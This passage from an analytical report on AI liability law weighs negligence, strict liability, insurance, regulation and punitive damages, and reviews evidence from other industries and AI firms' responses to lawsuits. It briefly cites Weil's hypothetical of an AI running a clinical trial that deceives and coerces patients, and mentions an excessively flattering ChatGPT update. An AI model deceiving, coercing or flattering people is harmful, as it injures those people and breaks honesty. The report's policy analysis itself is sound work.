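The comparison also assumes that the court knows which precautions were worth taking. To judge that, the court needs to know what each precaution would have cost and how much it would have reduced the risk. Under strict liability, the court only has to measure the harm. The developer, which usually knows more about its product, decides which precautions are worthwhile.

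Shavell describes the mistakes courts can make under negligence. If a court sets the standard of care too low, developers do only what it requires. If developers cannot predict the standard, they may take excessive care to avoid liability. If the standard is far too high, they may find it cheaper to ignore it and pay damages. Courts also leave precautions they cannot observe out of the standard, which for an AI model could include how carefully engineers chose the training examples.

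*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes using an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of its developer's care. This would work best for visible safeguards, such as a limit on which files an agent can delete. It would be less useful for judging whether the developer should have trained the model differently.

Negligence also gives developers little reason to look for new precautions. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that negligence requires only well-established safety practices, whereas strict liability rewards a developer for finding better ones. The difference matters for prompt injection, because no established practice fully prevents it.

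The choice between fault-based and strict liability can depend on what evidence the court has. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a fault-based approach for cases where a court can reconstruct how the user and the agent made their decisions. It accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when this evidence is unavailable, but points out that the developer may have controlled the logs. A developer that expects its logs to be used against it has a reason to keep fewer, unless courts treat missing logs as evidence against it.

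Product liability law is less strict than the liability in the model, because claimants must prove a defect. If a court accepts the remaining 3% risk as safe enough, the developer pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so its incentives are much the same as under negligence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes American product liability law as drifting toward negligence.

### How much people use a product

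Even a careful developer's product causes some harm, and the total depends on how many people use it. Suppose the fix in the example costs $4 per subscriber and leaves $3 of expected harm per subscriber. The developer would need to recover $7 from each subscriber under full strict liability, but only $4 under negligence. The lower price attracts some people who value the agent at less than its full cost, including the harm it does to others.

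Users who understood a product's risk to themselves would take it into account even if the price didn't include it. But many users underestimate that risk, and users are less likely to consider the risk to bystanders. Strict liability corrects for both by including the expected cost of harm in the price.

Liability also gives users less reason to protect themselves. Someone who expects full compensation for lost files may not bother to keep a backup. Reducing compensation when the user was at fault restores some of that incentive.

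### Features that developers withhold

Liability can lead a developer to remove a feature instead of making it safer. This is sensible if the feature does more harm than good. For example, few people would miss an agent's ability to delete files permanently without asking.

But a developer may also withhold features that are worth having, because it pays for much of the harm and receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a health feature would earn its developer $6 million, benefit users by a further $15 million and cause $10 million of expected harm. A developer that had to pay for 80% of the harm would lose $2 million, so it would withhold the feature even though the total benefit of $21 million is more than twice the harm.

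*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper on AI tools that give legal help, warns that liability alone can cause excessive caution when a technology is new and its risks are uncertain. To address this, Weil would subsidise beneficial uses of AI rather than let developers leave others to bear the harm. Subsidies are better targeted in principle, but the government would have to identify those uses and pay for them.

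### Harm larger than a company's assets

A company cannot pay more in damages than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would create $100,000 of liability the same as one that would create $30,000. Companies with few assets therefore take too little care and engage in too many risky activities.

Suppose a start-up with $20 million builds the agent in the example, disclaimers are void, and every victim would sue and win. The start-up can still lose only $20 million of the $100 million. Its expected cost is $2 million if it does nothing and $4.6 million in total if it makes the fix, so it does nothing.

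Large developers have much more to lose, but their models may also be able to cause much more harm. A company with $100 billion would bear at most a tenth of the cost of a $1 trillion catastrophe. It could reduce its exposure further by putting a risky product in a subsidiary with few assets.

One remedy is to make a richer company liable too, as the EU Directive does with the developer of a defective model. This improves safety only if the richer company can influence the poorer one. A model developer can set conditions for its customers. Under the AI LEAD Act, however, a clinic could have to pay for harm caused by a foreign developer's defective agent, and it can do little to influence that developer except choose another supplier.

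Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a more ambitious proposal, which would make the most advanced developers share liability for a catastrophe that one of them caused. Each would then benefit from making its rivals safer, for example by sharing tools for controlling models. However, a careful company would have to pay for a careless rival's mistakes and might be unable to make that rival cooperate.

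### Compulsory insurance

Companies with few assets also have little reason to buy liability insurance, because much of the premium would cover losses they could not pay themselves, but the law can require them to buy it. If the start-up had to insure the full $100 million, a fair premium would be about $10 million without the fix and $3 million with it. The fix would cost $4 million and save $7 million in premiums, so the start-up would make it.

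This works only if the insurer can tell whether the company has taken precautions. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) concludes that compulsory insurance generally improves care when insurers can observe it and weakens care when they cannot. If the insurer charged the start-up the same premium with or without the fix, the start-up would have even less reason to make the fix, because the insurer would pay for the harm.

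An insurer could easily check whether an agent asks before deleting files, but judging how well a model resists attacks would be much harder because developers' own test results can be misleading.

A minimum asset requirement does not depend on what insurers can observe, but it can shut out small companies whose products would do more good than harm. Compulsory insurance can also shut them out if they cannot afford the premium. Shavell therefore finds that the best requirement may be lower than the full possible harm.

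Weil proposes insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could not release a model unless an insurer agreed to cover it or the developer raised enough capital to cover the risk itself. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he said that policies at the time tended to cover at most about $10 billion. Compulsory insurance could therefore work for a start-up, but not for a catastrophe costing $1 trillion.

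### Punitive damages for near misses

No court can collect compensation for a disaster that bankrupts the company responsible or destroys the legal system. Weil would therefore charge developers for the risk of such disasters when a smaller accident reveals it. The developer would pay punitive damages on top of the victim's compensation, based on how much worse the accident could have been.

In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial and recruits patients by deceiving and coercing them. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation totals $10 million. The court also finds that using the system created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each patient would receive another $20 million.

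*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post in which Weil sets out the calculation, gives this formula for one claimant's share:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the expected harm that nobody could collect compensation for. CP is the claimant's compensation, and CT is the total harm that can be compensated. EP measures how much preventing the claimant's kind of injury would also prevent the catastrophe, and EA is the average EP across all the injuries. If precautions that halved the claimant's expected harm also halved the risk of catastrophe, EP would be 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, EP would be 0.2.

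In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that developers might work hard to prevent small, visible accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. The last part of the formula addresses this danger by awarding less for accidents whose prevention does little to reduce the risk of catastrophe, but this works only if a court can estimate that link.

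The proposal's main weakness is its reliance on estimates of the chance of catastrophe. If one expert puts that chance at 0.2% and another at 0.02%, the punitive damages could be $2 billion or $200 million. Weil argues that juries' errors are tolerable as long as they aren't biased in one direction, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. But there is no record of AI catastrophes with which to check for such bias. Weil replies that regulators have to make similar estimates, and must do so before they can learn from a failure how the system behaves.

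The award in the clinical trial example is also too small unless the near miss was certain. If only one in ten such systems fails visibly, a $2 billion award adds an expected cost of $200 million. The award would have to be $20 billion to match the risk, which is more than insurers would cover and enough to bankrupt many developers. The formula could correct for this by using the compensable harm expected in advance, but Weil suggests estimating it from the harm the system actually did.

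American law would also have to change. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. In Weil's example the ratio is 200 to one. Legislation could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but could not simply override a constitutional limit.

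Weil acknowledges that the scheme would fail if smaller accidents are unlikely to precede catastrophes. It also could not hold a developer liable for a release that pushes rivals to move faster and take less care. He has kept promoting the approach, including in a 2026 talk at Harvard College.

### What regulation adds

Regulation can require a precaution even if nobody would sue and the company could not pay. If a regulator ordered the start-up to make the $4 million fix and could enforce the order, the start-up's small assets would no longer matter. But the regulator has to know which fix to require, and according to an article in Lawfare, AI may have changed by the time a rule takes effect.

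Shavell shows why liability and regulation together often work better than either alone. In his example, companies could cause anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, and the regulator cannot tell which ones are more dangerous. Under regulation alone, the regulator should require each company to spend about $86 on precautions, which is too much for the safer companies and too little for the more dangerous ones.

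If the companies have $80,000 each and victims sue 90% of the time, liability alone works better than regulation alone, and using both works best. The regulator can then lower the required spending to $70, because liability leads the more dangerous companies to spend more. If the companies have only $60,000 each and victims sue half the time, liability adds nothing, and the regulator should go back to requiring $86.

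The two EU laws roughly follow this pattern. The Cyber Resilience Act sets minimum security requirements, and the Product Liability Directive adds liability. The combination is weakest when a hosted agent that people use only in a browser causes mostly financial loss. The Act does not cover such an agent, and people cannot claim for that loss under the Directive.

A safe harbour can remove the incentive to do more than the minimum. If the developer in the example could escape all liability by adopting a $1 million development process that did nothing to reduce the risk, it would do that instead of making the fix. If the safe harbour required the fix itself, the developer would make it and pay $4 million instead of $6.4 million. How well a safe harbour works therefore depends on the standard it requires developers to meet, and lawmakers who set that standard need the same technical knowledge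 as a regulator.

Weil wants any new AI regulation to state that it does not replace liability. Regulators can then require precautions that are known to work, while developers still have a reason to look for better ones.

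## What happened when makers faced liability

Studies of other industries offer some evidence that lawsuits make products safer, but they also show companies leaving risky markets. AI developers have changed their chatbots repeatedly since families began suing them in 2024. Regulators and journalists were usually pressing for the same changes, so it is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed.

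### Research spending and new products

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared manufacturers' liability costs with their research spending. The average level of liability in their sample raised research intensity (research spending relative to sales) by 15%, but very high levels reduced innovation. Liability seems to encourage companies to improve their products when it is moderate and to stop selling them when it is extreme. Research spending is only a rough guide to safety, because the research can be about anything.

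Courts may also be harder on new products than on familiar ones. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi (2012) describes asking state judges which of two drugs a company should sell. The old drug was known to kill one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new drug was one in 150,000, but the true rate could have been anywhere from zero to one in 50,000. Although the new drug was safer on average, 57% of the judges chose the old one. They were advising a company rather than deciding a case, but courts could react the same way to AI agents.

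*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020, a period with 37 large groups of lawsuits containing 215,483 individual cases. While a group of lawsuits was under way, typically for about seven years, the companies being sued introduced new products in the product category at issue about 40% less often. Their competitors also slowed down, but by less. Launches recovered soon after the litigation ended, and the researchers found no decline in other categories or in patents.

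Devices introduced after the litigation had fewer and less severe reported problems than earlier ones. The sued companies also appeared to put more resources into safety technology. This supports the case for liability but doesn't settle it, because people tend to sue over unusually bad devices, and a company's next device would probably be better than its worst one even without a lawsuit.

A seven-year slowdown would cover many generations of AI models, but there is little sign of one so far. Bernard and Hendrix note that OpenAI began rolling out Dots, a system of autonomous agents in ChatGPT, in October 2026, when the company already faced dozens of lawsuits.

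Galasso and Luo also found that public reports of device problems significantly affected the likelihood of lawsuits. To show this, they used the fact that the US Food and Drug Administration kept some reports in a separate, unpublished database until 2019. Manufacturers' reports under the Cyber Resilience Act go to authorities, so they may lead to few claims unless someone publishes them.

Liability can also affect companies that are not sued. In the early 1990s, after a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients whose implants had failed sued DuPont, which had supplied a small amount of Teflon for each one. DuPont and other suppliers then restricted sales of their materials for permanent implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that the suppliers' increased risk greatly reduced innovation in implants but had no significant effect on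 patents for the polymers themselves. In 1998 Congress passed a law protecting most such suppliers.

Developers of foundation models are in a similar position to DuPont. They may earn a few cents when a medical app sends a request to their model, but under the EU Directive an injured patient can sue them for the full harm if the model was defective. A developer could respond by making the model safer, or it could forbid medical uses and keep selling the same model to everyone else.

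### Small aircraft after 1994

Small planes last for decades, and their American manufacturers once faced claims over almost any plane they had ever built. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended their liability for planes with fewer than 20 seats once the planes were more than 18 years old. About 65% of the fleet was already past that age.

General aviation aircraft shipments fell from 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994, then rose to 2,816 in 2000, according to FlightGlobal's *Congressional watchdog says legislation has helped GA manufacturing to recover*. The watchdog credited the law with most of the recovery but also cited the strong economy and the growing popularity of shared ownership.

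Safety also improved, although the improvement had begun long before the law. According to GAO's *General Aviation* (2001), the accident rate fell from about 10 per 100,000 flight hours in 1982 to about 7 in 1998. Pilot error caused more than two-thirds of accidents.

*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) isolated the law's effect on pilots and owners. A manufacturer can do little to redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so any sudden change when the plane reaches that age should come from the people who use it. Helland and Tabarrok's 2008 working paper used a random sample of 20,000 aircraft, half of which had been in an accident, and weighted the results to match the whole fleet.

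The probability of an aircraft accident fell by about 13.6% when the manufacturer's liability ended, according to Tabarrok's summary of the published results in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). Owners retired old planes, and pilots flew less at night, wore seat belts more often and filed more flight plans. Much of the fall came from modest changes in how much and when people flew, so it doesn't mean each flight became 13.6% safer.

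The study shows that users take more care when they can't claim compensation. It can't show whether manufacturers then take less care, because it holds the product's design constant. It is therefore less relevant to hosted AI models, which their developers can change at any time, than to users' own precautions, such as keeping backups, and to open-weight models that the developer can no longer repair.

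### Limits on claims and accidental deaths

Many American states have limited injury claims since the 1980s, for example by capping damages for pain and suffering. In *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, Rubin and Shepherd (2007) compared accidental deaths not involving motor vehicles across states between 1981 and 2000. They estimated that the reforms together led to 24,000 fewer deaths. They argue that lower liability costs made protective goods and services, such as medicines, safety equipment and emergency doctors, cheaper and easier to get. Victims may also have been more careful, and the researchers could not distinguish between these explanations.

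The estimate seems fragile. An earlier draft put the figure at 14,222, according to *New Report Claiming Connection Between Cutting Legal Rights and Accidental Deaths* (2005) by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes such limits and calls the research "junk science". The largest categories of death were falls and poisonings, many of which have little to do with anything a manufacturer could be sued for. The estimated effect also depends on the type of accident. *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths* (2006), by the same researchers, estimated that the reforms had led to about 7,500 more road deaths.

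Results also differ by type of reform. *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2009) examined states that limited this rule, which lets a victim recover everything from one of several wrongdoers. Accidental deaths fell, which is consistent with potential defendants taking more care. One possible reason is that a company with few assets has little to fear if victims can collect everything from a richer one. The EU Directive keeps joint and several liability, so a start-up that builds an agent on a large developer's model could have the same weak incentive to take care.

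Evidence from hospitals points in the opposite direction to the 24,000 estimate. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) compared five states that capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005 with states that did not. Preventable harm to hospital patients rose after the caps. Such harm is a better measure of deterrence than total deaths because hospitals can prevent it. But the result may not carry over to software, because a developer makes one design decision for millions of users, while a hospital treats each patient individually.

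### Disclosure and breach notification in software

Software makers have rarely had to pay for defects, so there is little direct evidence of how liability affects them. Researchers have instead studied rules and practices that make security failures public and, like liability, penalize the company responsible.

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, to study how quickly companies released patches. Once someone had published a vulnerability, a company that had not yet fixed it was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Companies also fixed severe flaws faster. However, publication also helps attackers, who can read the same information.

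Telang and Wattal (2007) found that software companies lost about 0.6% of their stock market value on average when a vulnerability in their products became public. The study describes an earlier software market, in which most companies sold programs that customers had to patch themselves.

Breach notification laws require companies to tell people when someone has stolen their data. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared American states before and after they adopted such laws, using identity theft complaints from 2002 to 2009. The laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%. The true effect may have been larger, since people who learn of a breach are more likely to notice and report a theft. Some of the reduction could have come from victims watching their bank accounts more closely rather than from better security.

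Publicity probably works less well for prompt injection than for ordinary software flaws, because developers can't remove that weakness with a single patch.

### The dispute over product liability

Steven Shavell's economic model assumes that liability can make companies more careful, but he doubts that it does so for many products. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that only the safety liability adds beyond what customers and regulators already demand should count as a benefit. They think it often adds little for widely sold products. When a car is dangerous, for example, news spreads quickly, buyers go elsewhere, and regulators investigate.

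They support this with studies of three industries. Small aircraft makers' spending on liability claims rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, but the fatal accident rate fell more slowly than before. A study of American road deaths from 1950 to 1988 found that product liability had no measurable effect. Lawsuits over a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough rose from an average of two a year in 1978–80 to 217 in 1985–87, but the vaccine did not become safer. Liability raised the vaccine's price about twentyfold, and more than a million fewer preschool children received it.

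The two sides also spend more than a dollar on legal expenses for every dollar that reaches a victim of a product accident. Health insurance would often have covered part of the victim's loss anyway. Polinsky and Shavell accept that liability is more useful for products that few people buy and for harm to people who aren't customers, since they can't punish a company by shopping elsewhere.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that the law shouldn't be blamed for the poor state of the research. Few studies exist, and most use rough data, so their failure to find an effect doesn't show that there is none. Goldberg and Zipursky also consider aircraft and vaccines atypical, because a plane that tends to crash is useless as well as dangerous, and a vaccine maker has few alternative designs.

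Their strongest point is that lawsuits, publicity and regulation affect each other. A lawsuit can uncover documents that become news, and the news can prompt an investigation. Removing liability could therefore weaken publicity and regulation, the two pressures that are supposed to make it unnecessary. They also cite a 1983 study, based on interviews with executives of large companies, which found that product liability influenced design more than regulation or reputation did. The executives were often unsure what the law required them to change.

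In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell say that their critics, Goldberg and Zipursky, overstate their case against product liability, which they had called "often unwarranted" but not always so. They also point out that the critics cite no study showing that product liability reduced accident rates, and do not discuss its legal costs.

The medical device research now partly fills the first gap by linking product lawsuits to fewer and less severe problems in a regulated industry, where Polinsky and Shavell would expect liability to add little. It does not assess whether that improvement was worth the legal costs.

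The car evidence is also less negative than the overall statistics suggest. The researcher who found no measurable effect on road deaths examined five safety problems, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank. He concluded that liability had not been necessary for any of the improvements but may have made some of them happen sooner. Even a slightly earlier improvement can prevent injuries.

### Whether AI resembles cars and vaccines

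Customers can influence the design of the most popular chatbots, which are widely sold and constantly covered in the press. Users complained in April 2025 about an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and OpenAI withdrew it within days, four months before the Raine family sued. But users could see the flattery for themselves, whereas they can't see how well an agent resists prompt injection.

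Regulation is weaker for AI than it was for the products Polinsky and Shavell discuss. Aircraft and drugs need government approval in the United States, which has no comparable system for chatbots or agents. The main EU security duties for AI products do not apply until December 2027.

Many agents also come from small companies whose customers and problems get little press coverage. Polinsky and Shavell think liability is most useful for such products. Agents can also harm people who don't use them, for example by sending those people's data to an attacker. And while an injured person often has health insurance, few people are insured against an agent deleting their photographs.

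For now, Goldberg and Zipursky's position fits agents better, while Polinsky and Shavell's is more persuasive for visible faults in the best-known chatbots. This could change as regulation takes effect. The warning about legal costs applies to AI either way, because a claim may require experts to test a model thousands of times.

### What AI developers changed after lawsuits

The table sets the main changes at Character.AI and OpenAI beside the lawsuits and other pressures of the time.

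| Date | Legal pressure | What the company changed | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI's maker | Character.AI adds time reminders and clearer notices that its characters are not real | Press coverage of her son's death |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue | Character.AI announces a separate, more restricted model for teenagers | An investigation by the Texas attorney general |
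| September 2025 | The Raine family had sued OpenAI in August | OpenAI introduces parental controls | A federal inquiry and a Senate hearing |
| October 2025 | More families prepare to sue OpenAI | OpenAI restates its ban on tailored medical and legal advice without a licensed professional | A merger of several policies into one |
| November 2025 | More families had sued Character.AI | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | Regulators' questions, a new California law and a US Senate bill |
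| January 2026 | OpenAI faces a growing number of cases | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages | New child safety rules and a plan to allow adult content |
| February 2026 | Claimants blame GPT-4o for several deaths | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Few users still chose it |

The timing of the companies' safety changes suggests that lawsuits influenced them. OpenAI launched parental controls about five weeks after the Raine family sued, although ChatGPT had been available for nearly three years. Character.AI announced its first changes almost as soon as Garcia's case became public. It could hardly have designed them that quickly, so it probably started earlier, perhaps because it expected to be sued.

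The companies gave reasons other than the lawsuits. When Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s, it cited news reports and questions from regulators. This is weak evidence that lawsuits had no influence, because a company being sued has good reason not to suggest that it is responding to the claims. The change also cost the company relatively little, since it said minors made up less than 10% of its users.

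Meta announced changes to its chatbots after press coverage, without a similar lawsuit. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed the chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. About two weeks later, Meta said it was training them to avoid romantic conversations and discussions of self-harm with teenagers. By then, senators had also demanded answers.

Lawsuits probably sped up changes that publicity and regulators might eventually have forced anyway, much as in the car cases. The lawsuits may also have created some of that publicity. The changes focus on children, who feature in many of the early cases and whom regulators are most willing to protect. Adults who develop delusions have received less visible protection, and no injury claim has yet led to comparable changes to agents.

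There is little sign that the lawsuits led to stronger disclaimers, probably because the disclaimers were already strong. OpenAI's March 2023 terms, which long predate these cases, had the same "as is" clause and damages cap as its current terms. Its restated ban on medical and legal advice attracted attention in October 2025, but OpenAI said the rule was not new. A company that has already disclaimed as much as it can must change its product to reduce its liability further.

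It is much harder to tell whether users became safer. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated model gave acceptable answers in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they measure only what the model writes, so they don't show whether fewer people were harmed. Calvert quotes OpenAI's warning that dangerous conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly change the figures.

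Other assessments come from people with a stake in the result. Calvert reports that when Character.AI's maker settled with several families, it and the families' lawyers issued a joint statement praising the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on teenage safety. Praise agreed as part of a settlement is poor evidence that the steps worked. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states allege that some of the company's safeguards are easy to get around, but no court has examined that claim yet.

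Developers also have a reason not to measure these risks, because a claimant can use the results against them. Viscusi describes a jury that awarded $250 million in punitive damages against Chrysler over a minivan door latch. Chrysler had calculated that a better latch would cost 50 cents per vehicle plus $100,000 for new tools, and decided it was not worthwhile. In an experiment, mock jurors punished a company for doing such a calculation even though it had followed the government's method.

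OpenAI took a similar risk in 2025 by estimating that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. A court that treats such figures only as proof of guilt will discourage other developers from collecting them. Courts would do better to distinguish a company that measured a risk and reduced it from one that measured it and did nothing.

### What insurers exclude and require

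A general liability policy pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to these policies. The data company Verisk wrote the exclusions, which are optional, so their existence doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for some professional and management policies, which rules out claims based on almost any use of AI.

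An insurance exclusion leaves the company to pay victims from its own money. That may make a large developer more careful, but a start-up may not have enough to pay them.

Even large developers have trouble finding enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic were also considering using investors' money to pay claims. Insurers worry that one faulty model could cause thousands of losses at once.

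Other insurers have begun selling policies specifically for AI, and some of these come with safety conditions:

- Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, after its own experts assess them.
- Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. It tests a model first and can pay if performance later falls below the expected level. A chatbot that was right 95% of the time and fell to 85% could qualify.
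- The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up founded to insure agents, combines insurance with a safety standard, outside audits and repeated tests.

These policies create an incentive to reduce only the risks they measure. Armilla's policy compares a model with its own earlier performance, so an agent that was always vulnerable to prompt injection might never trigger a payment. Repeated attack tests are more useful for agents. No published record yet shows that insured agents cause less harm than others, and the market is too new for reliable claims data.

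### Features withheld from the EU

Several companies have released AI features late in the EU or left them out of a launch there, but they did not give liability as the reason.

| Company and feature | What happened in Europe | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Postponed in June 2023, launched in July | Questions from Ireland's data protection regulator |
| Apple Intelligence | Announced in June 2024 as delayed, reached EU iPhones in spring 2025 | The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law |
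| Meta's models that process images | Withheld from July 2024 | An "unpredictable" regulatory environment |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | Left out of the July 2025 launch | OpenAI said only that it was working on access |
| OpenAI's health feature in ChatGPT | Left out of the January 2026 launch | None specific to liability |

Meta's phrase could include liability, but at the time the company was in a dispute with European data protection authorities over training its models on users' posts. Apple objected to having to make its features work with competitors' products. Both companies were lobbying to change EU law, so they had an interest in blaming it for delays.

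The health feature is the most likely of these to raise liability concerns, because a wrong answer could injure someone. But OpenAI also withheld it from Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which are not bound by the new Directive, and excluded Switzerland from the agent launch. Data protection law better explains this pattern, since Switzerland and the United Kingdom have rules on sensitive personal data similar to the EU's. Medical device rules may also have influenced where the health feature launched.

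All of these decisions came before the new liability rules start to apply on 9 December 2026. The companies could have been preparing for those rules, but they already faced strict liability for at least some software under the 1985 directive. A better test will be whether, from 2027, developers release agents later in the EU than in Switzerland or the United Kingdom, and whether the EU versions require approval more often or have fewer powers. Researchers would still have to separate the new Directive's effect from that of the Cyber Resilience Act, most of which starts to apply a year later.
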